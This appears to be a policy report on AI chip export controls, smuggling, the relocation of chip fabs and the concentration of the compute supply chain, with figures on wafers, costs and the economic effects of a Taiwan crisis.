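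A treaty between rival states would need stronger evidence, such as a tamper-resistant counter on each chip. Nvidia's H100 has counters that record operations, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and an owner who controls the chip's internal software could probably falsify their records. Ansari cites an estimate that a secure version would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have it. If work had begun in April 2026, such counters would be widespread between late 2031 and 2034. The four years for deployment look realistic, because Epoch AI found that a leading chip is typically used to train frontier models for 3.9 years after its release.

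Ansari argues that the opportunity to build such features into most of the world's AI chips may close during those years if chip manufacturing becomes less concentrated. An agreement with Nvidia and TSMC would already not cover some chips, such as Huawei's Ascend processors, which made up about 6 per cent of the AI chips sold in 2025. Those processors would have counters only if China agreed to require them. Until then, an agreement with China would have to rely mainly on inspectors and on records of chips and electricity.

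## US export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to sell China the most powerful AI chips and many of the machines used to make them. No other government has used access to compute as a policy tool on this scale. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export office, writes and enforces the rules. It says the controls are meant to keep China from using advanced AI to modernise its armed forces, design weapons and extend surveillance.

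The Biden administration tightened the controls every year. The Trump administration has licensed some of the chips its predecessor blocked, but in November 2026 it issued the first rule that stops Chinese companies from renting large numbers of them abroad.

### Which chips need a licence

The 2022 rule covered chips that met two criteria, one for processing speed and one for the speed of data transfer between chips. Nvidia's A100 and H100 met both. Nvidia then made versions for China, the A800 and H800, with the transfer speed reduced from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

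A year later BIS dropped the connection test and added a measure of density. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) relies on two numbers:

total processing performance (TPP) = trillions of operations per second × length of each number in bits

performance density = TPP ÷ area of the chip in square millimetres

The H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,840. Its area is 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 19.5. A data-centre chip is in the strictest category if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. Companies could sell a band of weaker chips to China after giving BIS 25 days to object. Chips that aren't for data centres, such as gaming chips, are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800.

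BIS added the density test because customers could otherwise avoid the main limit by buying a larger number of smaller chips. If Nvidia cut the H100 design into quarters, each smaller chip would have a TPP of 3,960, which is under the main limit, but its density would still be 19.5.

Nvidia designed its H20 to fall just below the new limits as well. The chip performs 148 trillion operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9. The weaker band starts at a TPP of 2,400, or at a density of 3.2 for slower chips. The H20 also had fast high-bandwidth memory, which matters a great deal for running a finished model but isn't included in either formula. In April 2025 BIS told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 anyway.

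BIS can approve sales to China that require a licence, although it normally applies a "presumption of denial". Between November 2020 and April 2021, it reportedly approved exports worth more than $100 billion to Huawei and SMIC, both of which were on its Entity List of restricted companies.

### Chips made outside the United States

Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, so a rule covering only goods shipped from the United States would miss most of them. BIS covers them with the foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, US export law applies to a product made abroad with specified American technology or software, or in a plant that depends on American equipment, as practically every advanced fab does.

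BIS first used the rule against a single large chip buyer in 2020, when it stopped TSMC from making Huawei's processors. It extended the rule to advanced chips for China in general in 2022, and to more equipment and memory in December 2024. TSMC complies because it could not run its fabs for long without American machines, parts and software. Samsung and SK Hynix also depend on these, which gives the US government some control over their memory chips.

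The 2023 rule also takes into account who owns the buyer, so a firm headquartered in China needs a licence for these chips even for a data centre in another country. BIS restated this requirement in May 2026 because exporters were unsure whether it still applied after a later rule was withdrawn, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

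### Equipment, memory and the allies

Whether chipmaking equipment needs a licence depends on both the machine and what the buyer makes. Under the 2022 rule, a supplier needs a licence to equip a Chinese fab that makes logic chips at 16/14 nm or below, DRAM with a half-pitch of 18 nm or less, or flash memory with at least 128 layers. American citizens and companies anywhere in the world also need permission to help such a fab.

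The United States could not make its export controls work alone, because ASML is Dutch and several other leading toolmakers are Japanese. The Dutch government has never licensed the export of an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine to China. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* argues that this should in principle rule out Chinese production at 2 and 3 nm. After talks with Washington in early 2023, Japan began requiring export licences for 23 kinds of equipment in July, and the Netherlands began requiring them for ASML's more advanced deep ultraviolet machines in September. The Netherlands extended the requirement to two older models a year later.

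In December 2024 BIS restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to all of China and added 140 companies to the Entity List. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* lists the memory restriction as one of eight major actions in that month's rules. According to The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024), Japan and the Netherlands received exemptions from the new equipment rules in exchange for adopting their own controls. Huawei's shortage of HBM suggests that the memory controls have had an effect.

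The controls have a weaker record on equipment. American exports of chipmaking machines to China fell from $6.8 billion in 2021 to $4.2 billion in 2024, according to Congressional Research Service figures that exclude sales through third countries. But ASML's sales to China rose from 14 per cent of its revenue in 2022 to 36 per cent in 2024, as Chinese fabs bought older machines while they still could. BIS had defended the sudden start of the 2022 rule by arguing that six months' notice would have given Chinese fabs time to stockpile, but three governments negotiated over two years, which gave the fabs much longer.

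Listing companies one by one leaves gaps too. As of September 2025, the memory maker CXMT, which leads China's work on HBM, was not on the Entity List and could still buy American equipment.

### The diffusion rule and its withdrawal

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have put most of the world under chip licensing. The rule sorted countries into three tiers:

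- The United States and 18 close partners could buy freely.
- Most other countries faced a limit on total computing power, with easier terms for approved data centres.
- China, Russia and North Korea faced a presumption of denial.

The rule would have limited each middle-tier country to a TPP of 790 million through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. It would also have controlled the weights (the learned parameters) of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

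The rule was meant to stop chips, or the use of them, from reaching China through third countries. Chip companies objected to losing sales, and partner governments objected to being placed in the second tier. In May 2025, before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The administration took 18 months to publish the main replacement. During that time, companies could ship advanced chips to Malaysia or Singapore without a licence, unless the buyer was Chinese-owned or otherwise restricted.

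### Licences for Nvidia's sales to China

In August 2025 the administration approved sales of the H20 and a similar AMD chip to China in return for 15 per cent of the proceeds. The Congressional Research Service said this arrangement might conflict with the Constitution, which forbids taxes on exports, and with the export control law, which forbids BIS from charging for licences.

That December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 per cent of the proceeds going to the United States, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). This was a much bigger concession than allowing sales of the H20. The H200 does arithmetic as fast as the H100 and almost seven times as fast as the H20, and it has more memory than either.

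The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned the announcement into a rule on 15 January. BIS now reviews applications case by case for chips with a TPP under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is below both limits and Nvidia's newer Blackwell processors for data centres are above them. The exporter must certify, among other things, that:

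- sales to China will not delay American orders or take foundry capacity from them;
- total shipments of the product to China will not exceed half of what American customers have received;
- the buyer will screen anyone who uses the chips remotely;
- an independent American laboratory will test samples in the United States before export.

Under the last condition, chips made in Taiwan pass through the United States, where the government can collect its 25 per cent as an import tariff. A tariff is probably easier to defend in court than a charge on exports.

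The easier review applies only to chips going to China itself, so a Chinese company that wants H200s for a data centre in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial. This makes some sense if officials want to know where the chips are, but it leaves the hardware permanently under Beijing's jurisdiction.

A Commerce Department official said in July 2026 that deliveries of Nvidia's H200 chips to China had begun in very limited numbers, according to Caixin's *英伟达H200重返中国但收入占比不足1% 预计下财年营收增长70%* (2026). Unnamed sources in *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026) said that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips by late August, although the United States had approved up to 100,000 for each Chinese buyer.

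Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. It then stopped shipping them and left China out of its forecast (Betz, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, 2026). Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the quarter was $107.6 billion (Xinhua, *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*, 2026), so these sales made up about 2 per cent of it. At the H100's 2022 price of $34,000, $2.4 billion would buy about 70,000 chips.

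US conditions only partly explain the low sales. When the US government approved H20 sales to China in 2025, Chinese regulators raised security concerns about the chip, and they effectively blacklisted another that Nvidia had designed for China. The Chinese government seems to want a limited supply of Nvidia's best chips while protecting its own chipmakers' customer base.

### The rules in force in December 2026

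On 19 November 2026, BIS closed the largest remaining gap in the controls, which was Chinese companies' use of restricted chips in foreign data centres. Companies now need a licence to supply chips that they know will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS had described the problem in 2023 and asked for advice on what to do.

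"Significant" means an aggregate TPP above 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H100s. BIS adds up the chips in data centres that operate as a linked whole. Under the earlier training-run assumptions, that many chips would need more than a year to reach 10^25 FLOP, so the limit is low enough to keep Chinese developers from training a leading model in one foreign data centre. Operators that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence.

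The same rule adds a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exemption for American companies there. It also formally abolishes most of the diffusion rule.

| Subject | Rule in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chips above the H200's class, to China | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| H200 class and below, from the United States to China | Licence, reviewed case by case |
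| Controlled chips for Chinese-owned companies elsewhere | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| Data centres renting to Chinese companies | Licence above a total TPP of 12 million |
| Controlled chips to the five added countries | Licence, except for American companies |
| High-bandwidth memory, to China | Licence |
| Equipment for advanced fabs in China | Licence, plus Dutch and Japanese controls |
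| Model weights | No specific control |

The rule may still change, since the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is taking comments until 19 January 2027. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is unusual for an export rule and suggests that the White House no longer wanted to leave the matter to the Commerce Department. SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule came out, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The firm expects Chinese developers to do more of their training in China.

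Members of Congress want to write some of these controls into law. Bills introduced in 2025 would require the Commerce Department to set standards for security features in exported chips, including location checks, and would extend licensing to remote access. An amendment to a defence bill would have given American buyers first refusal on advanced chips, and the H200 conditions include part of that idea. The November rule does much of what the remote-access bill would do, but a later administration could undo a regulation more easily than a law. Location checks would still supplement the paperwork and occasional visits that officials rely on now.

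### Diverted chips and the Megaspeed affair

Epoch AI's estimate of 290,000 to 1.6 million smuggled H100-equivalents is consistent with a newer one from SemiAnalysis. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis thinks that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have reached China. At 1.3 kilowatts each, that would be about 1.2 million H100s, and more computing power if many are newer models. Even the low end of Epoch AI's range is about four times the 70,000 or so chips that Nvidia may have sold under licence in its best recent quarter.

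Prosecutors have proved far less than Epoch AI's median estimate. In a case the Justice Department announced in December 2025, a Texas company and its owner pleaded guilty after exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. At $34,000 each, that is fewer than 5,000 chips, or under 1 per cent of the estimate. The design-software company Cadence also pleaded guilty in 2025 over sales to a Chinese military university, and paid about $213 million in criminal and civil penalties.

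The largest scandal concerns Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia products, and that American officials were investigating whether it had helped Chinese companies evade the controls. The Commerce Department put the company on a trade blacklist in November 2026. According to The Independent, Secretary of State Marco Rubio had told Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, months earlier about a former Megaspeed executive's suspected contacts with a Chinese intelligence agency.

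[Company]'s chief executive, [name], resigned the same month after reports of a relationship with that former executive, and the board reinstated him 11 days later. American officials suspect the former executive of working for Chinese intelligence. Neither that allegation nor the blacklisting, which is an administrative decision, establishes a crime.

Huang said in May 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", but on 3 December he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (*The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026)). His testimony is an important admission about smuggling in general, but it does not show that Nvidia knew of particular shipments. Federal prosecutors have subpoenaed the company in criminal investigations of possible smuggling and are treating it as a witness.

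The committee is also examining the government. Critics interviewed for CBS News' *Lutnick should have prevented the diversion of sensitive Nvidia AI chips* ask whether Lutnick's friendship with Huang weakened the department's oversight. Lutnick says he has "nothing to hide" and has agreed to testify publicly on 17 December. Senators voted to subpoena him in case he changes his mind. If the dates are right, the delay is a serious failing whatever the motive, because blacklisting takes far less time than prosecution and needs less proof.

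Just before the US Congress hearings, Nvidia announced that cloud companies renting out its advanced chips would have to verify users' identity and location with a special tool, according to *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026). This could help prevent unauthorised renting, but it would do little about chips already in China, whose owners have no reason to use the tool.

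### Evidence that the controls have slowed China

In May 2025 Epoch AI put the American share of the large clusters it tracked at about 75 per cent and China's at 15 per cent. The controls created only part of this gap. American companies would be far ahead even if China could buy any chip it wanted, because they spend much more. Five large technology companies spent over $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to figures cited by ABC News, whereas Alibaba, one of China's biggest investors in AI, had planned about $53 billion over three years.

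Chinese developers say they are short of chips. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. DeepSeek's December 2025 technical report on its V3.2 model attributes the model's narrower world knowledge to less training compute. Tencent lowered its spending forecast in November 2025 because it could not get enough AI chips, although it had said in May that it had enough to train several more generations of models.

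These statements deserve some weight, particularly DeepSeek's, because a company gains little by publishing a weakness in its own product. But a shortage of chips is also a convenient excuse for a developer that is behind, and American companies complain of shortages too.

The controls have had less visible effect on Chinese models. Epoch AI found that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The lag in hacking tests was about the same in October 2026. The lag should have grown if the controls were steadily depriving Chinese developers of compute.

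The gap between Chinese and American models may be small partly because Chinese companies could legally buy H800s until late 2023, and those chips should stay useful for training leading models until about 2027. Smuggled and rented chips have also eased the shortage, and copying the outputs of American models lets developers get more from the compute they have. So the small gap may show that the controls have leaked badly, rather than that compute doesn't matter.

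### Slowing China or building up its industry

McGuire (2025), who worked on export controls at the White House and the State Department, told a House subcommittee that controls on chips and equipment are among the strongest tools the United States has in its technological competition with China. Supporters argue that Chinese fabs can't replace what Nvidia would have sold, and a rough calculation supports this. China accounted for about 13 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2025. The same share of Nvidia's latest quarterly data-centre revenue would be $14 billion, enough to buy about 410,000 H100-equivalents at $34,000 each. Huawei aims to make about 750,000 of its main AI processors in 2026, each roughly half as fast as an H100, for a total of about 375,000 H100-equivalents. Without controls, China might therefore have bought more computing power from Nvidia in three months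 than Huawei hopes to make in a year.

Nvidia could not have supplied all of that on top of its other orders, because TSMC's packaging capacity and the world's memory supply are already sold out. Some of the chips would have been diverted from American customers, which strengthens the case for controls if the aim is a relative lead.

The opposing case is that, in the longer run, the controls may be giving Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese chipmakers a captive market, which subsidies never could, as Castellano (2026) argues in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*. Engineers who have to use Huawei's chips also write software for them and report faults, which erodes Nvidia's main advantage over its rivals. Revenue from these customers pays for the next design. This is the learning-by-doing argument for tariffs, applied to foreign export controls.

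This effect is surely real, but lifting the controls would not necessarily reverse it, contrary to what critics often assume. Beijing set its goal of a self-sufficient chip industry in 2014, years before the controls, and when Washington reopened sales in 2025, Beijing steered companies away from buying the newly allowed chips. If China would protect its chipmakers anyway, selling it Nvidia chips adds to its computing power without doing much to hold back Huawei.

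The argument that controls accelerate China's own industry is also much stronger for chips than for equipment. A Chinese developer can switch from Nvidia to Huawei within months and accept worse performance, but a Chinese fab without EUV machines has no comparable alternative. A captive market does little to shorten the time needed to develop such a machine. On present evidence, the equipment and memory controls look like the more durable part of the policy. The chip controls look like a way to gain a few years, though smuggling and rental have cancelled part of that gain.

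The next two or three years would help settle the dispute if the November rule and better enforcement cut off most of the foreign compute that Chinese developers use. If the lag between Chinese and American models then grows well beyond seven months, the controls work when officials apply them. If the lag stays the same, either Chinese chips have replaced the lost compute or leading models need less compute than supporters of the controls believe.

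Huawei's sales outside China would be a good test of the opposing view. Buyers in the Gulf or South-East Asia can often choose Nvidia, so large orders from them would mean that Huawei's captive market at home had made it a real competitor. Inside China, the best evidence would be rising output of AI chips made with Chinese memory and Chinese lithography machines. If output still depended on stockpiled HBM and ASML's older equipment, that would show only that the controls had not yet taken full effect.

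## How moving chip production changes who can control compute

US export rules already cover AI chips made in Taiwan, and the Dutch government decides who may buy the machines that print them. Moving a fab to Arizona therefore does little to help the US government keep chips from China. The stronger reason to move it is that a war or blockade could stop chips from leaving Taiwan. But the United States still lacks most of the packaging and memory production needed to make finished AI chips from wafers.

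### What a fab on home soil adds

A government can control a chip by having it on its territory, having legal authority over the company that makes it, owning it, or being able to stop others from getting it. Different countries and companies often hold different kinds of control over the same chip. The table shows who holds each kind for an AI processor that Nvidia designs in California and TSMC makes with ASML's machines.

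| | Fab in Taiwan | Fab in Arizona |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chip is during production | Taiwan | Arizona, then usually Taiwan for packaging |
| Whose law the fab must obey | Taiwan's, plus US export rules | American |
| Who owns the fab | TSMC | TSMC |
| Who owns the chip before its sale | Nvidia, once TSMC hands it over | The same |
| Who can stop production or sale | Taiwan, the United States, the Netherlands | The United States, the Netherlands and, in part, Taiwan |

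Owning chips gives the least control over them. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia was left with 600,000 to 700,000 H20s it could not sell when BIS began to require licences for them in April 2025. In January 2026, Nvidia had $8.8 billion of unfinished products, much of it presumably at packaging plants in Taiwan. If Taiwan were blockaded, Nvidia would still own the products there but could not collect them.

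Moving a fab to the United States matters largely because it puts the fab under American legal authority. Washington can use export rules to stop TSMC from selling a chip, but not to make it produce one. Congress could require a plant in Arizona to fill American orders first, and inspectors could enter it without Taiwan's consent. Taiwan would keep some influence, because TSMC develops its processes there. Mickle's *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored* describes an unofficial government rule that TSMC must introduce its newest technology in Taiwan first.

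A domestic fab can also depend on foreign parts. Every fab needs dry vacuum pumps, and the GAO reports that tampering with them could shut down entire production lines. No American plant made these pumps until the CHIPS programme gave Edwards $18 million towards one in New York state.

The Netherlands is in the opposite position to a country with a fab. It makes no leading-edge chips, but nobody can equip a new EUV fab without buying from ASML. Washington has some influence over ASML as well, because the company makes parts of its EUV light source in San Diego. Akimitsu explains why losing a scarce input is worse than paying more for it:

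percentage rise in a product's cost = input's share of that cost × percentage rise in the input's price

If an input makes up 1 per cent of a product's cost, doubling the input's price raises that cost by only 1 per cent, but losing the input stops production. Akimitsu applies this reasoning to minerals, which cost very little per chip. EUV machines cost far more, but TSMC's profit margins are high enough to absorb a large price rise, whereas a refusal to sell it the machines would stop its next fab.

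Export bans take effect at different speeds. A ban on new machines works slowly because the installed ones keep running. Withholding spare parts and service engineers would work faster. A ban on design software stops new designs but not chips already in production, while a ban on finished chips works immediately. A fab in Arizona would give the United States chips if Taiwan's fabs stopped, which none of these bans would do.

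### How many wafers a training run needs

A training run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days takes about 32,000 chips like Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI converts chips into wafers like this:

wafers = chips ÷ (chips per wafer × chip yield × packaging yield)

The H100 measures 814 square millimetres, so about 60 fit on a wafer if the outer three millimetres are unusable. Epoch AI puts yields at advanced nodes at 50 to 85 per cent, with large chips at the lower end, and packaging yields for this type of chip at 95 to 99 per cent. With yields of 65 and 97 per cent:

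32,000 ÷ (60 × 0.65 × 0.97) = about 850 wafers

The processors for this run would take between 650 and 1,100 wafers, depending on the chip yield. TSMC's first Arizona fab can probably start about 25,000 wafers a month, so it could start that many in roughly a day. The processors would still take months to reach a data centre, because wafers spend weeks in the fab and Epoch AI allows another ten weeks for packaging, testing and shipping.

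If the fab made nothing else for a year, it could supply about 11 million H100-class processors. That is more than half the computing power that chip companies had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Other parts of the supply chain could not easily match that output.

| Input | Needed for a year's output | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Packaging | 39,000 packaging wafers a month | 39% of the CoWoS capacity expected at the end of 2026 |
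| High-bandwidth memory | 910 million gigabytes, worth $11–14 billion | 31–39% of the world market in 2025 |
| Electricity | 15 gigawatts before cooling | 3% of US generation in 2025 |

The packaging row assumes that 25 processors fit on a packaging wafer, since each needs room for its memory. The memory row uses 80 gigabytes per processor and a price of $12 to $15 a gigabyte, which Epoch AI gives for an older type of HBM. Memory would run short sooner with newer processors, which use more of it. Nvidia's B300, for example, has 288 gigabytes for its two large chips, or 144 for each. Electricity may be the hardest input to expand quickly, because a new American power plant typically waits about five years for a grid connection, according to Akimitsu.

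In the middle case for 2030, the United States would need 210,000 wafers a month to reach its 20 per cent target. If all those wafers carried AI processors, packaging them would take more than three times the CoWoS capacity expected at the end of 2026. Most would carry other chips, but the 20 per cent figure is still a poor guide to how many AI chips the country could make.

Past wafer use supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used about 90 per cent of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM in 2025, but only 10 to 12 per cent of its advanced logic wafers. The low end of that range is about 380,000 wafers. The first Arizona fab alone could make 300,000 a year, almost four-fifths of that number.

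Logic wafers have since become scarcer. Epoch AI points out that in 2024 and 2025, AI chip designers could get more of them by outbidding the makers of phone and computer chips. By April 2026, TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) described 3 nm capacity as a scarce resource too. SemiAnalysis expects AI to take about 60 per cent of TSMC's 3 nm-class wafers in 2026 and 86 per cent in 2027. AI chip designers will then have few other buyers to outbid, so a country's share of wafers will be a better indicator of its AI supply than it was in 2025.

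It will still say nothing about packaging and memory. A better measure of security is how many complete AI units the country could make if Taiwan were cut off:

secure output = the smallest of (working processors, processors it can package, processors it can supply with memory)

For the United States, packaging is probably the smallest of the three. *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, puts the American share of world assembly, testing and packaging revenue at under 3 per cent. Intel's plant in New Mexico could not fill the gap quickly, because designers would have to adapt processors planned for CoWoS, TSMC's packaging method. Until the packaging and memory plants due in 2028 open, the secure output of Nvidia's current chips is close to zero, however many wafers plants in Arizona make.

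Component costs also suggest that logic gets too much attention. According to Epoch AI, memory rose from 52 to 63 per cent of the four designers' component spending between early 2024 and late 2025, while logic stayed at 13 to 14 per cent.

A government that only wanted chips for its own training runs would need much less than a fifth of the world's wafers. One set of 32,000 processors would require 850 logic wafers, about 1,300 packaging wafers and 160,000 stacks of memory. A small production line for each, all in safe places, would protect that supply better than several more logic fabs without packaging.

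### What a war or blockade would cost

The case for moving fabs out of Taiwan rests on very large estimates of what a crisis would cost. Bloomberg Economics (2026) gives the most complete estimate. Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) quotes Bloomberg's figure for a blockade. The Institute for Economics and Peace gives its own estimates on its website, Vision of Humanity. Mickle reports on a confidential study McKinsey did for the SIA in 2022, and Rhodium Group has an older estimate of lost sales.

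| Estimate | Event | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Economics | War between the US and China | $10.6 trillion, or 9.6% of world GDP, in the first year |
| Bloomberg, quoted by Chatham House | Blockade | 5% of world GDP |
| Institute for Economics and Peace | War | $10 trillion |
| Institute for Economics and Peace | Blockade | $2.7 trillion |
| McKinsey for the SIA | No chips from Taiwan | 11% of US output and 16% of China's |
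| Rhodium Group | Disrupted chip supply | Up to $1.6 trillion a year in company revenue |

The estimates agree fairly well on a war but not on a blockade. One blockade estimate, five per cent of world GDP, is about $5.5 trillion, twice the Institute's figure. The estimates also differ on the United States, which would lose 6.6 per cent of its GDP in Bloomberg's war scenario.

Bloomberg's model assumes, based on 2024 capacity, that losing Taiwan would remove 62 per cent of the world's most advanced logic chips and 31 per cent of less advanced ones. It then cuts output in the industries that use those chips by about as much, because a car maker that lacks one chip can't finish the car. Lost trade and a fall in financial markets add to the damage. Most other estimates put Taiwan's share of the most advanced chips at around 90 per cent, which would make the loss larger. Stockpiles would reduce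 the loss at first. The McKinsey study found that many of the biggest American technology companies could keep going for several months.

Moving a tenth of the world's leading-edge capacity from Taiwan to the United States would reduce the lost supply in this model from 62 to 52 per cent. This reduction of about a sixth would apply only to products that use advanced chips, and only if the new fabs don't depend on Taiwan for packaging. The financial and shipping losses would mostly remain.

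Whether the insurance is worth its price depends on the chance of a war:

value per year = chance of war in a year × loss × part of the loss avoided

The United States would lose about $2 trillion in Bloomberg's war scenario. If the chance of war is 1 per cent a year and the new fabs would prevent a tenth of the loss, they save an expected $2 billion a year. The $31.7 billion in CHIPS grants would then take 16 years to pay off, or longer if the tax credits are counted. If the chance is 5 per cent, the grants would pay off in about three years. Nobody knows the true probability, though Bloomberg Economics thinks it is low but rising.

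The insurance also depends on where the fab is. Bloomberg's war scenario includes damage to port capacity in Japan and South Korea, so TSMC's fab in Kumamoto offers less protection than one in Arizona. South Korea also makes most of the world's HBM, so a war that closed its ports could stop AI chip production in Phoenix even if Phoenix had all the packaging it needed.

Data centres would keep running on the chips they already had, so the immediate effect on AI would be slower growth in computing power. The United States has most of those chips and would keep its lead for several years, but neither it nor its companies could add much capacity.

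Some people worry that moving fabs will make a war more likely, because China has less reason to hold back if the world depends less on Taiwan. Mickle reports that American chip executives similarly told officials in 2021 that they doubted Xi Jinping would damage China's own economy by seizing the island. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, told them that a government may take territory even when doing so harms its economy. Both arguments are speculative. Since Taiwan should still have most leading-edge capacity in 2030, the new fabs have probably not changed Beijing's calculation much.

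### Whether concentrated supply is an asset

Spreading production could also make AI harder to govern. In *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett (2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development. Under the plan he considers, they would ban training above a compute limit, move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres and make sure that new chips went only there. The plan is feasible partly because so few plants make AI chips. Barnett calls this concentration "a governance asset that should be actively preserved" and considers its loss difficult to reverse.

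The wafer calculation partly supports his argument. The 850 wafers for a large training run are 3.4 per cent of a month's output at one Arizona-sized fab, and less than 0.1 per cent of the world's projected monthly output in 2030. An inspector who checked only monthly totals could easily miss them. Fabs track every wafer individually, so honest records would show that wafers were missing. The danger is that a government could help a fab falsify those records, and each new country with a leading-edge fab adds one more government to trust.

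Belfield replies that the companies that dominate the supply chain are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so a small group of friendly governments could agree on rules for AI chips. A fab that moves from one of these countries to another stays within the group. Barnett partly agrees, since he would let chipmaking equipment go to countries that are likely to accept future inspections. He and Belfield therefore have little reason to disagree about fabs in Arizona or Kumamoto.

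The reply is weaker over the long term, because a fab can run for decades and a friendly government can lose the next election. Allies also disagree with Washington now, as their objections to the 2025 diffusion rule showed. Barnett warns that more countries may stop siding clearly with either the United States or China, and a country with its own fab would have one less reason to follow American rules.

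Akimitsu's measure of concentration helps to show which kind matters. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which competition authorities use, adds up the squares of the market shares:

HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + …)

On the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, a measure of market concentration, a monopoly scores 10,000, and US authorities consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Cloud computing scores 1,410, high-bandwidth memory 4,174, CoWoS packaging 8,100 and EUV machines 10,000.

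Suppose that Taiwan has 90 per cent of leading-edge capacity, all of it TSMC's, and that many small producers share the rest. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index of concentration is then about 8,100, whether measured by country or by company. If TSMC moves a tenth of world capacity to Arizona, Taiwan has 80 per cent and the United States 10 per cent. The index by country falls to about 6,500, but the index by company stays at about 8,100. A war over Taiwan would disrupt less of the world's supply, but regulators would still have one main company to deal with.

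By this measure, paying TSMC to build abroad does little to weaken control of compute. Japan's support for Rapidus weakens it more, because it creates another company that could make AI processors. But Rapidus also needs ASML's machines, and as long as every leading-edge fab needs them, the Dutch government and its allies can put pressure on any fab that breaks the rules. A second maker of EUV machines, in a country that refused inspections, would weaken control more than several new fabs in allied countries. China's EUV prototype is therefore a greater threat to the kind of control Barnett wants than anything the CHIPS Act has paid for.

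Keeping production in Taiwan also poses a risk to governance. If China took the island, other governments could lose access to the fabs that make most AI chips. The fabs could not run for long without foreign parts, but no one could be sure where the chips from their last months of production had gone. Barnett also expects a war between the United States and China to rule out an agreement on AI. The concentration worth preserving is in companies and equipment, and it doesn't depend on keeping the fabs in the place most exposed to a war.

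Industrial policy can change some kinds of concentration more easily than others. Akimitsu compares where minerals lie with where companies refine them. China has 32 per cent of the world's graphite reserves but processes 93 per cent of its graphite, so the concentration comes from processing plants that other countries could also build. He tests this only for minerals. Fabs seem similar, since subsidies have helped move some of them, but money alone has not yet produced a second supplier of EUV machines. A new fab also does not reduce China's power over materials. China makes 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in some chips, and banned its export to the United States in 2024.

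### Conditions attached to subsidies

A grant contract also gives a government control that can extend beyond the plant the grant pays for. Companies that accept CHIPS Act grants may not substantially expand chip production in China for ten years. Under the Commerce Department's 2023 rules, they can expand the capacity of an advanced fab there by no more than 5 per cent, and that of a plant for older chips by less than 10 per cent. They may build a new plant there for older chips only if at least 85 per cent of its output goes into products used in China.

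The contracts' limits on growth matter because TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix all have fabs in China. Washington can already restrict the equipment that goes into those fabs, but the contracts also limit growth that the export rules would allow.

If a company breaks the China limits or misses certain milestones, Commerce can demand the grant back. That is a modest threat to TSMC, the largest recipient, whose $6.6 billion grant equals about 13 days of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The government has more power before it pays. According to Mickle, it cut the planned grants to Intel and Samsung by a combined $2.3 billion when the companies failed to find enough customers. It later gave up much of that power over Intel by releasing the money in return for shares.

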